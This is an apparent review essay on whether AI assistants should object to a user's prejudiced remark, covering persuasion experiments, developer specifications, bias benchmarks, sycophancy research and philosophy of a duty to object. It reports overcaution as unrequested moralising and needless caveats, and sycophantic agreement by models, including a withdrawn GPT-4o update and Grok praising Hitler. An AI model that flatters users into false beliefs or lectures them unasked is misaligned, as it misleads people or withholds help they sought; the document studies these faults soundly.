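Nobody has run that comparison, but several research teams have had AI models argue with people about prejudiced beliefs, feelings towards minorities or abusive comments. Most of these experiments took place under favourable conditions. Participants had signed up for a study, and the researchers chose the topic and instructed the model to change people's minds. The results are a better guide to what a planned conversation can achieve than to what happens when an assistant objects to a passing remark.

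### Debunking antisemitic conspiracy theories

Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, studied 1,224 American adults who thought at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories was more likely true than false. One theory was that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events for their own benefit. These beliefs are prejudiced as well as false, because they attribute sinister motives to people for being Jewish. About half of those who completed the initial survey accepted at least one of the six theories.

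In the January 2025 experiment, participants first described their belief in their own words and gave their evidence for it. An AI model condensed this into a single statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group discussed the belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second discussed the pros and cons of working from home with the same model. The third also discussed working from home with the model, then read a bare statement that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous.

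For the debunking conversations, the researchers told the model to make the strongest possible case in simple language, avoid flattery, and focus more on facts than on scolding people. The table compares the debunking group's ratings with those of each of the other two groups. All scales run from 0 to 100, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Outcome of the debunking conversation | Against the unrelated chat | Against the bare statement |
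|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the participant's own version of the theory | −13.1 (−15.7 to −10.5) | −9.3 (−12.1 to −6.4) |
| Belief in the theory as worded in the survey | −11.7 (−15.0 to −8.4) | −9.1 (−12.4 to −5.7) |
| Favourability toward Jews, all participants | +1.0 (−0.6 to 2.5) | +0.5 (−1.0 to 1.9) |
| Favourability toward Jews, the 266 who began below 50 | +7.3 (3.5 to 11.2) | +6.1 (2.1 to 10.0) |

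The 13-point drop in confidence is an effect size of 0.64, which means that someone who had the debunking conversation had roughly a 67% chance of ending up less confident than someone who had talked about working from home. Earlier experiments on conspiracy theories about other subjects found drops of 12 to 17 points, so the connection with prejudice does not seem to have made these beliefs much harder to correct. But the drop was smaller among participants who believed the theories most strongly and those who viewed Jews least favourably.

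In a conversation, the model can respond to each person's own reasons, which varied a great deal. Among people who believed that Jewish groups are trying to change the make-up of the American population, 60% of the supporting claims came from only one participant each, so a leaflet would not have addressed most of them.

### A label without evidence

The difference between the table's two columns implies that the bare statement also lowered participants' confidence, by about four points compared with the unrelated chat. This is less than a third of the debunking conversation's effect. The statement did not noticeably make people less favourable toward Jews, so there is no sign of backlash on that measure.

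Most of the change in belief required the model to do more than condemn the belief. The evidence it gave was probably what mattered, and Rabb and colleagues cite research on other conspiracy theories that attributes the effect mainly to the facts in the model's replies.

But their own experiment cannot isolate the effect of the evidence, because the debunking group also had a whole conversation about the subject while the other group read a single message. The bare statement in that message was also milder than a reproach, since it criticised the belief without accusing the participant of being a bad person.

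Rabb and colleagues included this group partly to check whether participants were telling researchers what they wanted to hear. The bare statement made the study's purpose fairly obvious, yet ratings changed little, so politeness is unlikely to explain the whole effect of the debunking conversation. It may still explain some of it, since a person who has spent several messages losing an argument could feel more pressure to concede than someone who has read one statement.

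### From beliefs to feelings, and a month later

The debunking conversation changed participants' beliefs about Jews more reliably than their feelings toward them. Average favourability did not change significantly. Most participants started above the midpoint of the scale, so many may have had little hostility to reduce.

Among the 266 participants who started below the midpoint, favourability rose by 7.3 points, an effect size of 0.45. The researchers had planned to test whether the effect depended on initial feelings, which makes this less likely to be a chance finding from a search through many subgroups. The average rise across all participants was only about one point, so the other participants' ratings must have stayed roughly the same or fallen very slightly.

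Rabb and colleagues measured belief in a specific claim after a conversation devoted to refuting it. The human challenges that left prejudiced beliefs almost unchanged were mostly brief objections to stereotyped answers, and researchers then measured general attitudes. These results therefore do not show that machines are better than people at changing prejudiced beliefs.

The researchers contacted participants again after about five weeks, and 896 responded. In the debunking group, average confidence in the conspiracy theory had fallen from 82 before the conversation to 67 straight after it. It was now 70, so most of the drop had lasted. However, the control group had also become less confident, which narrowed the gap between the groups.

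Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49% of the effect on belief remained a month later, along with 53% of the effect on favourability among people who had initially viewed Jews unfavourably. They calculated these figures from how well each person's immediate change predicted their change at one month. This method makes the estimates more precise, but the researchers did not randomly assign how much each person changed.

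A simpler test compares the groups as originally assigned. In that comparison, the debunking conversation still had a significant effect on belief a month later, but not on favourability among participants who were initially unfavourable. This subgroup was small, so a lasting improvement in their feelings is possible, but the experiment does not establish it.

### Stories and shared values

Some prejudice does not depend on a claim that evidence can refute. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had an AI model imitate deep canvassing. They randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with it about either immigration or smartphones.

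The conversation about immigration slightly reduced prejudice (effect size 0.12) and slightly increased support for pro-immigration policies (0.14). The reduction in prejudice was still detectable five weeks later, at about 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, even though the follow-up took place during the 2024 US election campaign.

People's views changed most when the model asked about their experience of immigration, they said they had none, and the model then told them a specific immigrant's story. Exchanges that only gave information did not predict change. Factual correction has worked against conspiracy theories, but someone can dislike undocumented immigrants without holding any particular false belief about them. The researchers did not randomly assign the type of exchange, and people who readily admit that they have no experience of a subject may be easier to persuade about it.

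*Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,877 American adults in November 2024. Participants first answered a questionnaire about how much they valued care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. About half then had a conversation of roughly six exchanges with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue for transgender rights by appealing to each person's own values. For instance, it might cite medical associations' guidelines to someone who valued authority. The control group had no conversation.

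The table shows the estimated effects, adjusted for people who dropped out. Warmth is in points on a 100-point scale, and the other two outcomes are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Straight after | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward transgender people | 3.9 (2.4 to 5.5) | 1.7 (−0.7 to 4.7) |
| Support for transgender rights | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.16) | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |
| Intention to act, for example by signing a petition | 0.23 (0.15 to 0.31) | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.17) |

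Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the effects had weakened considerably after a week. This is clearest for people's intentions. The estimate for support for rights hardly changed, but only 1,155 people completed the follow-up, and the confidence interval widened to include zero. The later results are therefore compatible with either a small lasting change or none.

The immediate results are open to doubt too. About 12% of the people assigned to the conversation dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If the chatbot had annoyed those who left the most, the conversation would look more successful than it was. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about the dropouts, only the effect on intentions stayed above zero. The study also had no group that received a bare statement, which makes it harder to rule out that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

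The model often failed to tailor its arguments as instructed. In about nine out of ten conversations it relied most heavily on fairness, whatever the participant cared about. The two values it emphasised most were the participant's top two in only 36% of conversations. A closer match was associated with a larger immediate increase in warmth, but not with any further gain a week later. The researchers did not randomly assign how close the match was.

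An AI model cannot do deep canvassing quite as a person can, because it has no life story to exchange. Crabtree and colleagues allowed their chatbot to simulate personal stories. An assistant that did this with the landlord, for example by inventing a friend who had struggled to find a flat, would be deceiving them. It could instead relay a true story about someone else. If the immigrants' stories in the study by Costello's team were real, this would be closer to what the team found most promising.

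Another experiment found a lasting change, although it measured support for policies instead of prejudice. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had chatbots argue that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Support for this and related policies rose by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 0.21 points of the increase remained five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy worked about as well.

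### Shared identity and a receptive manner

People tend to favour those they see as part of their own group, so another way to reduce prejudice is to widen their idea of who belongs to it. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) tested this with 658 white Americans who were not of Latin American descent. Each participant had five rounds of conversation with GPT-4o. Depending on the participant's group, the model stressed that Latin American immigrants and other Americans share one identity, that immigrants can be both American and Latin American, or that the groups are separate and hard to reconcile. A control group talked with the model about technology.

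Both inclusive conversations made participants less likely to see immigrants as a separate group, with effect sizes of about 0.3. Neither significantly improved beliefs about diversity. The researchers also invited participants to sign up for emails from three organisations that help immigrants. Participants signed up for an average of 0.30 organisations after the conversation about a shared identity and 0.31 after the one about dual identity, compared with 0.27 in the control group. These differences could easily have arisen by chance.

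People in the shared-identity group did say they were more willing to take action such as petitioning (effect size 0.24). This is weak evidence, because the overall test for differences among the four groups was not significant. The study also excluded about 35% of the people assigned to the shared-identity conversation because they could not correctly say what it had been about, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers had already relaxed their original rule, which would have excluded 65%. Exclusions this uneven undermine the random assignment. The study took all its measurements in a single session, so it cannot show whether people kept seeing immigrants differently.

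The conversations that emphasised separateness did not significantly change any of these outcomes. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that AI models can't increase prejudice, because one short conversation may add little to views that people already hear elsewhere.

Hruschka and Appel's test of political chatbots provides the best evidence on how an AI model's manner matters when it disagrees. A blunt chatbot and a receptive one, which acknowledged participants' views, moderated those views about equally, with effect sizes of 0.28 and 0.27 compared with an unrelated control chat about firefighters. But people who had talked to the receptive chatbot felt warmer toward their political opponents, scoring 0.55 standard deviations higher on a warmth scale than those who had talked to the blunt one and 0.23 higher than the control group. The blunt chatbot therefore seems to have made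 people colder toward their opponents than the control chat did.

Participants were also far more willing to talk to the receptive chatbot again (effect size 1.35), which could matter for an assistant meant to raise a subject more than once. But when participants later replied to another person's opinion on a different topic, those who had talked to the receptive chatbot were no more receptive than the other participants. The researchers measured everything straight after the conversation, so it is unclear how long any of the effects lasted.

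Hruschka and Appel themselves point out a risk in applying this approach to prejudice. A chatbot that treats a racist view as one reasonable position among others may convince people that the view has merit. An assistant could reduce this risk by telling the landlord that losing three months' rent is a serious problem and then disagreeing that the tenants' nationality explains it.

### What happened on Reddit and Twitter

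Foote and colleagues measured what people went on to do, whereas the experiments so far mostly asked people what they thought, felt or intended to do. Between August 2023 and April 2024, they recruited 893 Reddit users from seven large communities after moderators had removed their toxic comments. Everyone had agreed to talk to a chatbot, but the researchers randomly assigned some to a control group that never received a message from it.

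The researchers tested five chatbots. Three began with the removed comment. One of these explained why it was inappropriate, another used stories to do so, and the third referred to the community's rules. The other two began with a broader question, one about productive conversations and the other about something users had done online that they were not proud of. The broader questions drew less hostility and more reflection, with users reflecting in 38% of conversations with one of these two chatbots. Users resisted the stories and the reminders of the rules, which suggests that methods that help human canvassers may seem patronising when a chatbot uses them on someone who has just broken a rule.

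In one of the encouraging conversations, a user explained an insulting comment by calling the other person stupid, and included that person's nationality in the insult. The chatbot replied that name-calling was disrespectful and offered to suggest better ways to express the concern, and the user eagerly accepted. The exchange might improve the user's manners, but the chatbot did not question whether nationality had anything to do with the matter, so the user could learn to express the prejudice more politely and still hold it.

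None of the five approaches significantly changed users' behaviour. Over the next month, users' comments were no less toxic on average than the control group's, the proportion of toxic comments did not fall, and moderators did not remove their comments less often. For the two chatbots with broader questions, the researchers also checked whether Reddit suspended users' accounts, and found no significant difference. With 553 conversations, or about 110 per approach, the study could have missed a small benefit, but combining the approaches did not reveal one either.

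Foote and colleagues consider several explanations for the gap between what people said and what they did. Users who reflected on their behaviour may rarely have posted toxic comments before, leaving little room for improvement. Those with a more toxic history were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot. Many users also said they already knew their behaviour was wrong, so helping them to recognise this would not have told them anything new. However, reflective conversations did not predict better behaviour afterwards, nor did hostile ones predict worse behaviour.

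The models behind these chatbots are now several generations old. But even if a current model held better conversations, that might not help users who already know what they should do and don't do it.

Researchers have also tested AI-written counterspeech, with worse results. Bär and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, ran a field experiment with 2,664 users of X (formerly Twitter). Some users who had posted hate speech received a standard reply, others received one that a language model had tailored to their post, and a control group received no reply. Replies of both types either appealed to empathy or warned of the consequences of misbehaving online.

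The standard warnings significantly reduced hate speech, but the tailored replies did not and may have backfired. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) describes the possible harm as an increase in toxicity. The tailored replies, unlike the standard warnings, were specific to the post and written by a model, so the comparison cannot show which difference caused the problem.

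The success of the standard warnings is also hard to reconcile with the earlier Twitter experiment by Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, in which empathetic messages had some effect and warnings had none. The best message may depend on the exact wording, the users or the state of the platform at the time, so neither experiment is enough to justify choosing one style for every assistant.

Cima and colleagues tried to improve tailored replies by testing 36 combinations of training and background information. They used Llama 2, a relatively small model from 2023, to generate replies to toxic comments in political communities on Reddit. People recruited online found some replies more suitable and persuasive when the model had seen the preceding conversation and the commenter's earlier comments. Several other kinds of tailoring made the replies seem worse. These are onlookers' opinions, so they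 do not show whether the people who wrote the toxic comments would have changed their behaviour.

### From experiments to everyday conversations

Studies that asked about attitudes had better results than those that measured behaviour. This could mean that people change their minds without changing what they do, but the studies also differed in other ways. Most of the attitude studies gave survey volunteers arguments about a group or a policy. The Reddit and Twitter studies used a chatbot or a reply to try to correct people who had already been abusive. No study has followed the same people from a conversation about a prejudice to a decision that affects a member of the group, such as whom to accept as a tenant.

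Getting people to take part is also harder outside a survey. Chen and colleagues point out that a message has to reach people before it can persuade them, and that most experiments guarantee that it reaches them. Most of the Reddit users whom Foote and colleagues invited did not take part. An assistant has an advantage because the landlord is already reading its replies, but the landlord is looking for a letter and may skip anything else.

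An assistant also has less information about its user than the chatbots in these experiments had about participants. Rabb and colleagues gave their model each participant's belief, confidence rating and supporting reasons before the conversation began. Crabtree and colleagues gave theirs a profile of the participant's values. The landlord has written half a sentence about tenants' nationality, which could reflect a firm conviction or passing irritation. To tailor an argument to the landlord, the assistant would first have to ask questions, which would turn a request for a letter into a conversation about the landlord's views.

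In most of these experiments, researchers told the model to persuade people, and sometimes told it exactly how. A general-purpose assistant has to do the task the user asked for, which may not include persuading them about something else. The experiments therefore show what models can do when told to argue, but provide little evidence of what an assistant without such instructions would tell users.

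Almost no experiments have tested what happens when an AI objects to prejudice, unasked, in the middle of another task. In the burger-ordering experiment by Mücksch, Brendel and Siems, a chatbot interrupted a task, but participants were imagining the situation and the subject was food. The Reddit users had at least agreed to discuss their behaviour. The counterspeech studies tested unrequested replies, but these were public and addressed people who were posting hate speech and had not asked a machine for help. These studies don't show whether the landlord would reconsider, ignore the objection, or keep the same view and leave the remark out next time.

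It is also unknown how long the reply needs to be. An assistant writing the tenancy letter could add one sentence with a relevant fact, such as the share of tenants from that country who paid on time. That would be more informative than the bare statement Rabb and colleagues tested and much shorter than their debunking conversation. If the evidence produced most of the effect in their experiment, one good fact might achieve a useful part of it. But if answering each person's own reasons mattered more, a single sentence might do little better than the bare statement.

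## What developers ask of assistants and what assistants do

When the landlord uses an ordinary assistant, no researcher has told it to argue, so its reply depends largely on how its developer trained it. OpenAI has published a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, each describing the behaviour the company wants. Both documents contain reasons to object to the landlord's remark and reasons to leave it alone.

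### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version in May 2024, lists both "discourage hate" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. An assistant cannot fully do both when a user voices a prejudice. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* compromised by asking models to avoid steering users towards an agenda and to give critical feedback where appropriate.

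The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Next come OpenAI's system-level rules, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and the context of a user's request can be enough to override them. OpenAI puts as many of its own instructions as it can at this lowest level, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to roast them. The model should generally do so, despite a lower-ranking policy against abuse.

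Under this ranking, a letting agency that builds its own app could tell the model to draft letters without commenting on anything else, and the model would normally comply. The root rules are mostly about severe harm and breaking the law, so they don't cover a passing remark about tenants. A letter demanding a double deposit from tenants of one nationality is much closer to what they cover, because such discrimination is illegal in many countries.

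OpenAI also addressed sycophancy in the 2025 version, writing that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The claim "they never pay" fits that description.

OpenAI reorganised the document again on 29 October 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's announcements, lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style, which leaves more to the model's judgement, including how to word a disagreement.

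### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) relies more on explained values than on ranked rules. It lists "lecturing or moralizing when no one asked", needless caveats, and assuming bad intent on thin evidence among the familiar faults of an overcautious assistant. Reproaching the landlord would probably be unrequested moralizing, and treating half a sentence as proof of racism would probably be assuming bad intent on thin evidence.

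Anthropic also holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than many people set for themselves. It asks Claude not to tell even white lies, and to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude should also volunteer relevant information by default, though other considerations can outweigh this. So Claude should not pretend to agree with the landlord to keep the conversation pleasant, and it has some reason to mention that most tenants from that country pay on time.

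On political and moral controversies, Anthropic wants Claude to serve people on all sides, as a judge or civil servant would, and generally not to volunteer opinions. This reticence applies to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic says that reticence does not justify false balance, and that Claude should state clear empirical facts even when they are unwelcome. Claude therefore has more reason to keep its opinion to itself when a user says that a council should house citizens before foreigners, which is mostly a question of values, than when a user says that a whole nation fails to pay rent, which is an empirical claim.

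### Where the principles conflict

The table applies the main principles in the two documents to the landlord's request.

| Principle | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the user's intent (OpenAI) | Write the letter and nothing else |
| Human agency (OpenAI) | Leave the landlord to form their own view of the tenants |
| Honesty (both) | Do not agree that the tenants never pay |
| Volunteering relevant information (Anthropic) | Perhaps mention the payment figures |
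| No unrequested moralising (Anthropic) | Do not call the landlord prejudiced |
| Avoiding harm to others (both) | Leave nationality out of the letter, and refuse to help with a discriminatory deposit |

The documents clearly rule out agreeing with the landlord's claim and nearly rule out reproaching him for it. They do not settle whether the assistant should stay silent, ask a question or correct the claim. Much depends on what "relevant" means. The payment figures are relevant to the landlord's belief, but they would not improve the letter, which is about one tenant who is two weeks late.

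*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, a proposal from the independent research organisation Forethought, says an assistant that disagrees should "State your view, give your reason, and move on." The assistant should be more willing to disagree when the stakes are high and the principle is uncontroversial, and should hold back if the user would find the comment preachy or irrelevant. This would allow one sentence of disagreement with the landlord. But the people most attached to a prejudice are probably the most likely to find any objection preachy, so an assistant that closely followed the condition about preachiness would mostly correct people who hardly needed it.

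Other large developers have published less, and what they have published favours restraint. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app discourage passing judgement on a user's point of view. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it wanted the model to respond to different viewpoints without judging them. xAI publishes the standing instructions for its assistant, Grok. In July 2025 they included a line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line that month, after Grok posted praise of Hitler on X. None of this advice prevents an assistant from correcting a false claim about tenants, but it gives little encouragement to do so unasked.

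### Neutrality rules for US government purchases

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that set out two principles for models bought by US federal agencies. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

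In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put the two principles into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. The order covers what the government buys, so it does not apply to a landlord using a commercial assistant. It could still influence that assistant, because a company may prefer to train one model for all its customers.

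Suppose an official in a federal housing office makes the landlord's remark to an assistant the agency has bought. A factual correction fits the truth-seeking principle well, particularly if the assistant gives its source and admits any uncertainty. A reproach is riskier for the supplier, because the order counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI, and an assistant that explained the remark in those terms without being asked might seem to break the neutrality principle. Saying nothing about the remark would be safest for a supplier worried about losing a contract, although the order does not require it.

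### How models respond to a biased user

Developers' published rules are only a rough guide to how their assistants behave. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 document that its models did not yet fully reflect it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' documents, found significant gaps. Its examples include an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, which OpenAI's rules prohibited. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

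Researchers who test how models respond to prejudice disagree about what a good answer is. In *DyMT-ESB*, Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) tested whether models express bias over the course of a conversation. They had GPT-4o mini play a user who asked questions related to 240 stereotypes about age, appearance, disability, gender, race and religion. The simulated user adapted its questions to the replies but had instructions not to state the stereotype. GPT-4o mini also judged each reply, counting it as biased if it endorsed, validated, normalised or justified the stereotype.

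Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 each gave at least one biased reply in 18% to 20% of five-turn conversations. When Hida and colleagues extended the conversations to ten turns with six models, a further 8% to 11% produced their first biased reply, depending on the model. The share of conversations with at least one biased reply can only rise as conversations get longer, but the share of biased replies at each turn did not rise steadily, and models often returned to unbiased answers after giving a biased one.

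The landlord does state a stereotype, so the tenancy case is closer to FairMT-Bench, an older test that Hida and colleagues ran for comparison. In one part of the test, a scripted user gives stereotyped misinformation in the early turns, and the last turn tests whether the model has absorbed it. The table compares this with a single direct question about the stereotype.

| Model | Biased reply to one direct question | At least one biased reply after stereotyped misinformation |
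|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 84% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 91% |
| Phi-4 | 4% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 4% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2% | 98% |

Models that almost never endorse a stereotype when asked about it directly can therefore go along with it once it is part of the conversation. But these rates probably overstate the risk with a leading assistant. All six models are small or cheap, and the scripted user ignores the model's replies, which makes the conversations odd. The judge was also fallible. Three of the researchers checked 125 replies, and agreement between their majority verdict and the judge's was 0.70, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.76 among the researchers themselves.

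In another stress test, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Diesner (2025), in *CoBia*, found that 11 older models often failed to reject biased follow-up questions.

Both tests classify replies only as biased or unbiased, and a neutral reply counts as unbiased just as an outright rejection does. An assistant that wrote only "Here is your letter" would probably pass, as would one that rebuked the landlord, although a strict judge might say that silence normalises the remark. The tests can therefore show that a model agrees with prejudice too readily, but not whether it challenges prejudice too seldom or too often.

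### Whether a stated belief changes the answer

In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) tested whether models tell users what they already believe. They wrote 20 statements, each beginning "I personally believe" or "I personally think", on ten topics ranging from gravity to abortion. One pair of statements was about whether LGBT people should have equal rights in all areas of life. A yes-or-no question followed each statement. In some versions the user only stated the belief, and in others the user also asked the model to focus on evidence supporting it or on evidence challenging it.

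Every belief had an opposite, so a model that gave the same answer whatever the user believed would agree with the user 50% of the time. A model that always agreed would score 100%. The table gives each model's results.

| Model | Sided with a belief the user only stated | Followed a request to support or challenge the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 84% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 54% | 81% |
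| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 73% |
| Apertus 70B | 51% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52% | 59% |

Stating a belief hardly affected the models' answers. Only Qwen and GPT-5 Nano sided with the user significantly more than 50% of the time. On LGBT rights, the models together sided with the user 56% of the time, a small but statistically significant tilt. An explicit request had a much larger effect, even on questions of established fact. Raising the reasoning effort, in the models that allowed it, made no difference.

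These results are fairly reassuring about the landlord's passing remark, but less so about a landlord who writes, "Give me the evidence that people from there don't pay." An assistant is at fault if it agrees with a false claim because the user asked for support, but following a request for one-sided evidence is not always wrong. Someone preparing for a debate may want only one side, and the figures in the right-hand column include models that obeyed a request to challenge the user.

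The forced choice also limits what the experiment can show. Adas and colleagues treated a steady answer as the ideal, and models seldom avoided the question, except sometimes, mostly on LGBT rights and abortion. The landlord has not asked whether tenants from that country pay, so an assistant that would give a steady answer if asked might never bring it up.

The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, sets a more demanding standard. In an index published in January 2026, it scored six leading models on how well they recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist material in more than 25,000 conversations. The tasks included agreeing or disagreeing with statements, answering open questions, and dealing with documents and images containing such material. Claude scored highest, with 80 out of 100, and Grok lowest, with 21.

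On this index, a model gains marks for rebutting the claim, so a neutral reply that would pass the other tests can lose marks. That standard is reasonable when a user asks about an antisemitic claim or wants help promoting one, but it is less relevant to a remark made in passing. The index also covers claims hostile to Zionism, and people disagree about which of these are prejudiced, so part of each score depends on the organisation's definitions.

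### What agreement does to users

Developers try to train sycophancy out of their models because it comes back easily. Companies use people's ratings of replies in training, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The best-known evidence of how sycophancy affects users is research by Myra Cheng and colleagues, reported in Fortune. They found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including in cases that involved deception or harm. In their experiments, participants discussed personal conflicts with either a sycophantic model or one more willing to disagree. Those who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again.

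Steve Rathje and colleagues reported similar results for political opinions in 2025, in three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with a chatbot that agreed with participants made their views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it was unbiased, but they considered the disagreeing one highly biased.

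Rathje's team found that the one-sided facts in agreeable replies made people's views more extreme, while the validation made the conversation enjoyable. If that is right, an assistant could sympathise with the landlord about the lost rent without doing much harm, as long as it did not also supply reasons to distrust the tenants. This fits Hruschka and Appel's finding that a chatbot could acknowledge people's views and still moderate them.

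Cheng's participants were judging their own behaviour towards someone they knew, and Rathje's were discussing policy, so neither set of experiments was about prejudice towards a group. An assistant that agreed with the landlord about the tenants might plausibly make the landlord surer of the belief and less inclined to treat the next applicant fairly, but that is an inference from research on other topics. The experiments also compared agreement with disagreement, and the landlord's assistant might do neither. They provide a strong reason not to agree with a prejudiced remark, but a much weaker reason to object to it.

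### Unwanted moralising

There is less research on the opposite fault, though developers clearly hear about it from users. In March 2026, OpenAI updated its GPT-5.3 Instant model to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said the change directly reflected user feedback. In October it announced an update to correct the other fault, making GPT-6 less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans. Such feedback shows that caveats annoy some users, but not how many, or whether any of the caveats were useful.

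In an experiment on refusals, Mingqian Zheng and colleagues had 480 people judge replies to requests that a model might reasonably decline. Giving general information while leaving out the dangerous details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The requests were not about prejudice, but the result suggests that the landlord would take a letter with a short correction far better than no letter.

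The closest evidence on moralising comes from the Reddit users who found a chatbot condescending when it reminded them of their community's norms. They may have been more irritable than usual because they had just had a comment removed. Hildebrand's first experiment also showed that annoyance is a poor measure of whether an objection worked, at least when the challenger is human. But a user who finds an assistant preachy can switch to another in seconds, and may choose one that agrees with them.

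Moralising does most damage when the user has said nothing prejudiced. Suppose one message in 20 contains a prejudiced remark, and an assistant correctly classifies 90% of both prejudiced and unprejudiced messages. Out of 1,000 messages, it would catch 45 of the 50 prejudiced ones and wrongly flag 95 of the other 950. If it objected every time, about two thirds of its objections would go to people who had quoted a statistic, reported a bad experience or repeated someone else's insult. The models in SDARE-Bench were much less accurate. The best current assistants are probably better, but prejudiced remarks may be rarer than one in 20, which would make false alarms a larger share of its objections.

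When an assistant wrongly suspects prejudice, asking a question does less harm than reproaching the user. If it asks whether a particular tenant has paid late before, a landlord who was only describing two former tenants can answer without feeling accused. A good test of assistants would therefore mix prejudiced remarks with harmless ones that resemble them, count both unwarranted and missed objections, and record the form of each objection, such as a question or a reproach. No published test of the leading assistants appears to do all of this.

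## The case for a duty to object

A test can count an objection as missed only if the assistant ought to have made it. One argument that people ought to object to prejudice has four premises:

1. Prejudiced statements harm people.
2. Letting such a statement pass adds to the harm or signals agreement.
3. Objecting reduces the harm at a modest cost.
4. Anyone who can reduce a harm at a modest cost should do so.

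The argument is easiest to assess when the listener is a person. Suppose the landlord says at a dinner party that tenants from a certain country never pay, and a friend wonders whether to object. Lackey (2018), in *The Duty to Object*, bases much of the friend's duty on the idea that a good person prevents at least some serious harms when this requires very little sacrifice. Howard, in *Terror, Hate and the Demands of Counter-Speech*, points out that the popular advice to answer dangerous speech with more speech doesn't specify who has to answer, what they have to do, or why anyone may demand it of them. All three questions are harder to settle when the only listener is an AI assistant.

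### What harm the remark does

The harm is easy to see if one of the dinner guests comes from the country in question. Lackey writes that racist and sexist comments can undermine a person's sense of self and breed hatred and violence. In *Hate Speech in Public Discourse*, Lepoutre accepts that public hate speech attacks the dignity of its targets, although he thinks answering it is a better remedy than banning it.

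The landlord's remark is much milder than hate speech. But in *The Philosophy of Counter Language*, Cepollaro and Caponetto (2023) compare discriminatory talk, both subtle and blatant, to toxins that build up in the body. On this view, a remark that does almost no harm by itself can still contribute to serious harm.

Most of this harm occurs only when other people hear the remark. When the landlord types it to an assistant, nobody else is there to be insulted or to pick up the stereotype. Tenants may still suffer if the landlord turns them away or demands larger deposits, but that harm would come from a belief the landlord already held. In a private chat, the remark is therefore mainly a sign that harm may follow.

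Lackey also gives a reason to object that applies even when no one else is listening. She argues that people have a duty to help each other avoid false beliefs, at least when a small correction is enough. Someone who knows that a colleague's data are wrong should say so even if nothing practical depends on it, and the colleague could fairly resent their silence. If an assistant knows that 91% of tenants from the country paid on time, it seems to have a similar reason to tell the landlord. But this reason applies to any false belief, including one about when a restaurant closes, so it doesn't give prejudice special importance. It also supports correcting a user's false belief, but not reproaching the user for it.

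### Whether silence signals agreement

The friend at dinner may worry that saying nothing will look like agreement. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has defended a version of this idea, which *Silence and Objecting* (Lackey, 2018) describes and rejects. Goldberg starts from the view that conversation is cooperative, so a listener who privately rejects a claim but keeps quiet risks misleading others about what the listener thinks and about whether the claim is true. Others may therefore assume that silence means acceptance unless they have evidence against it.

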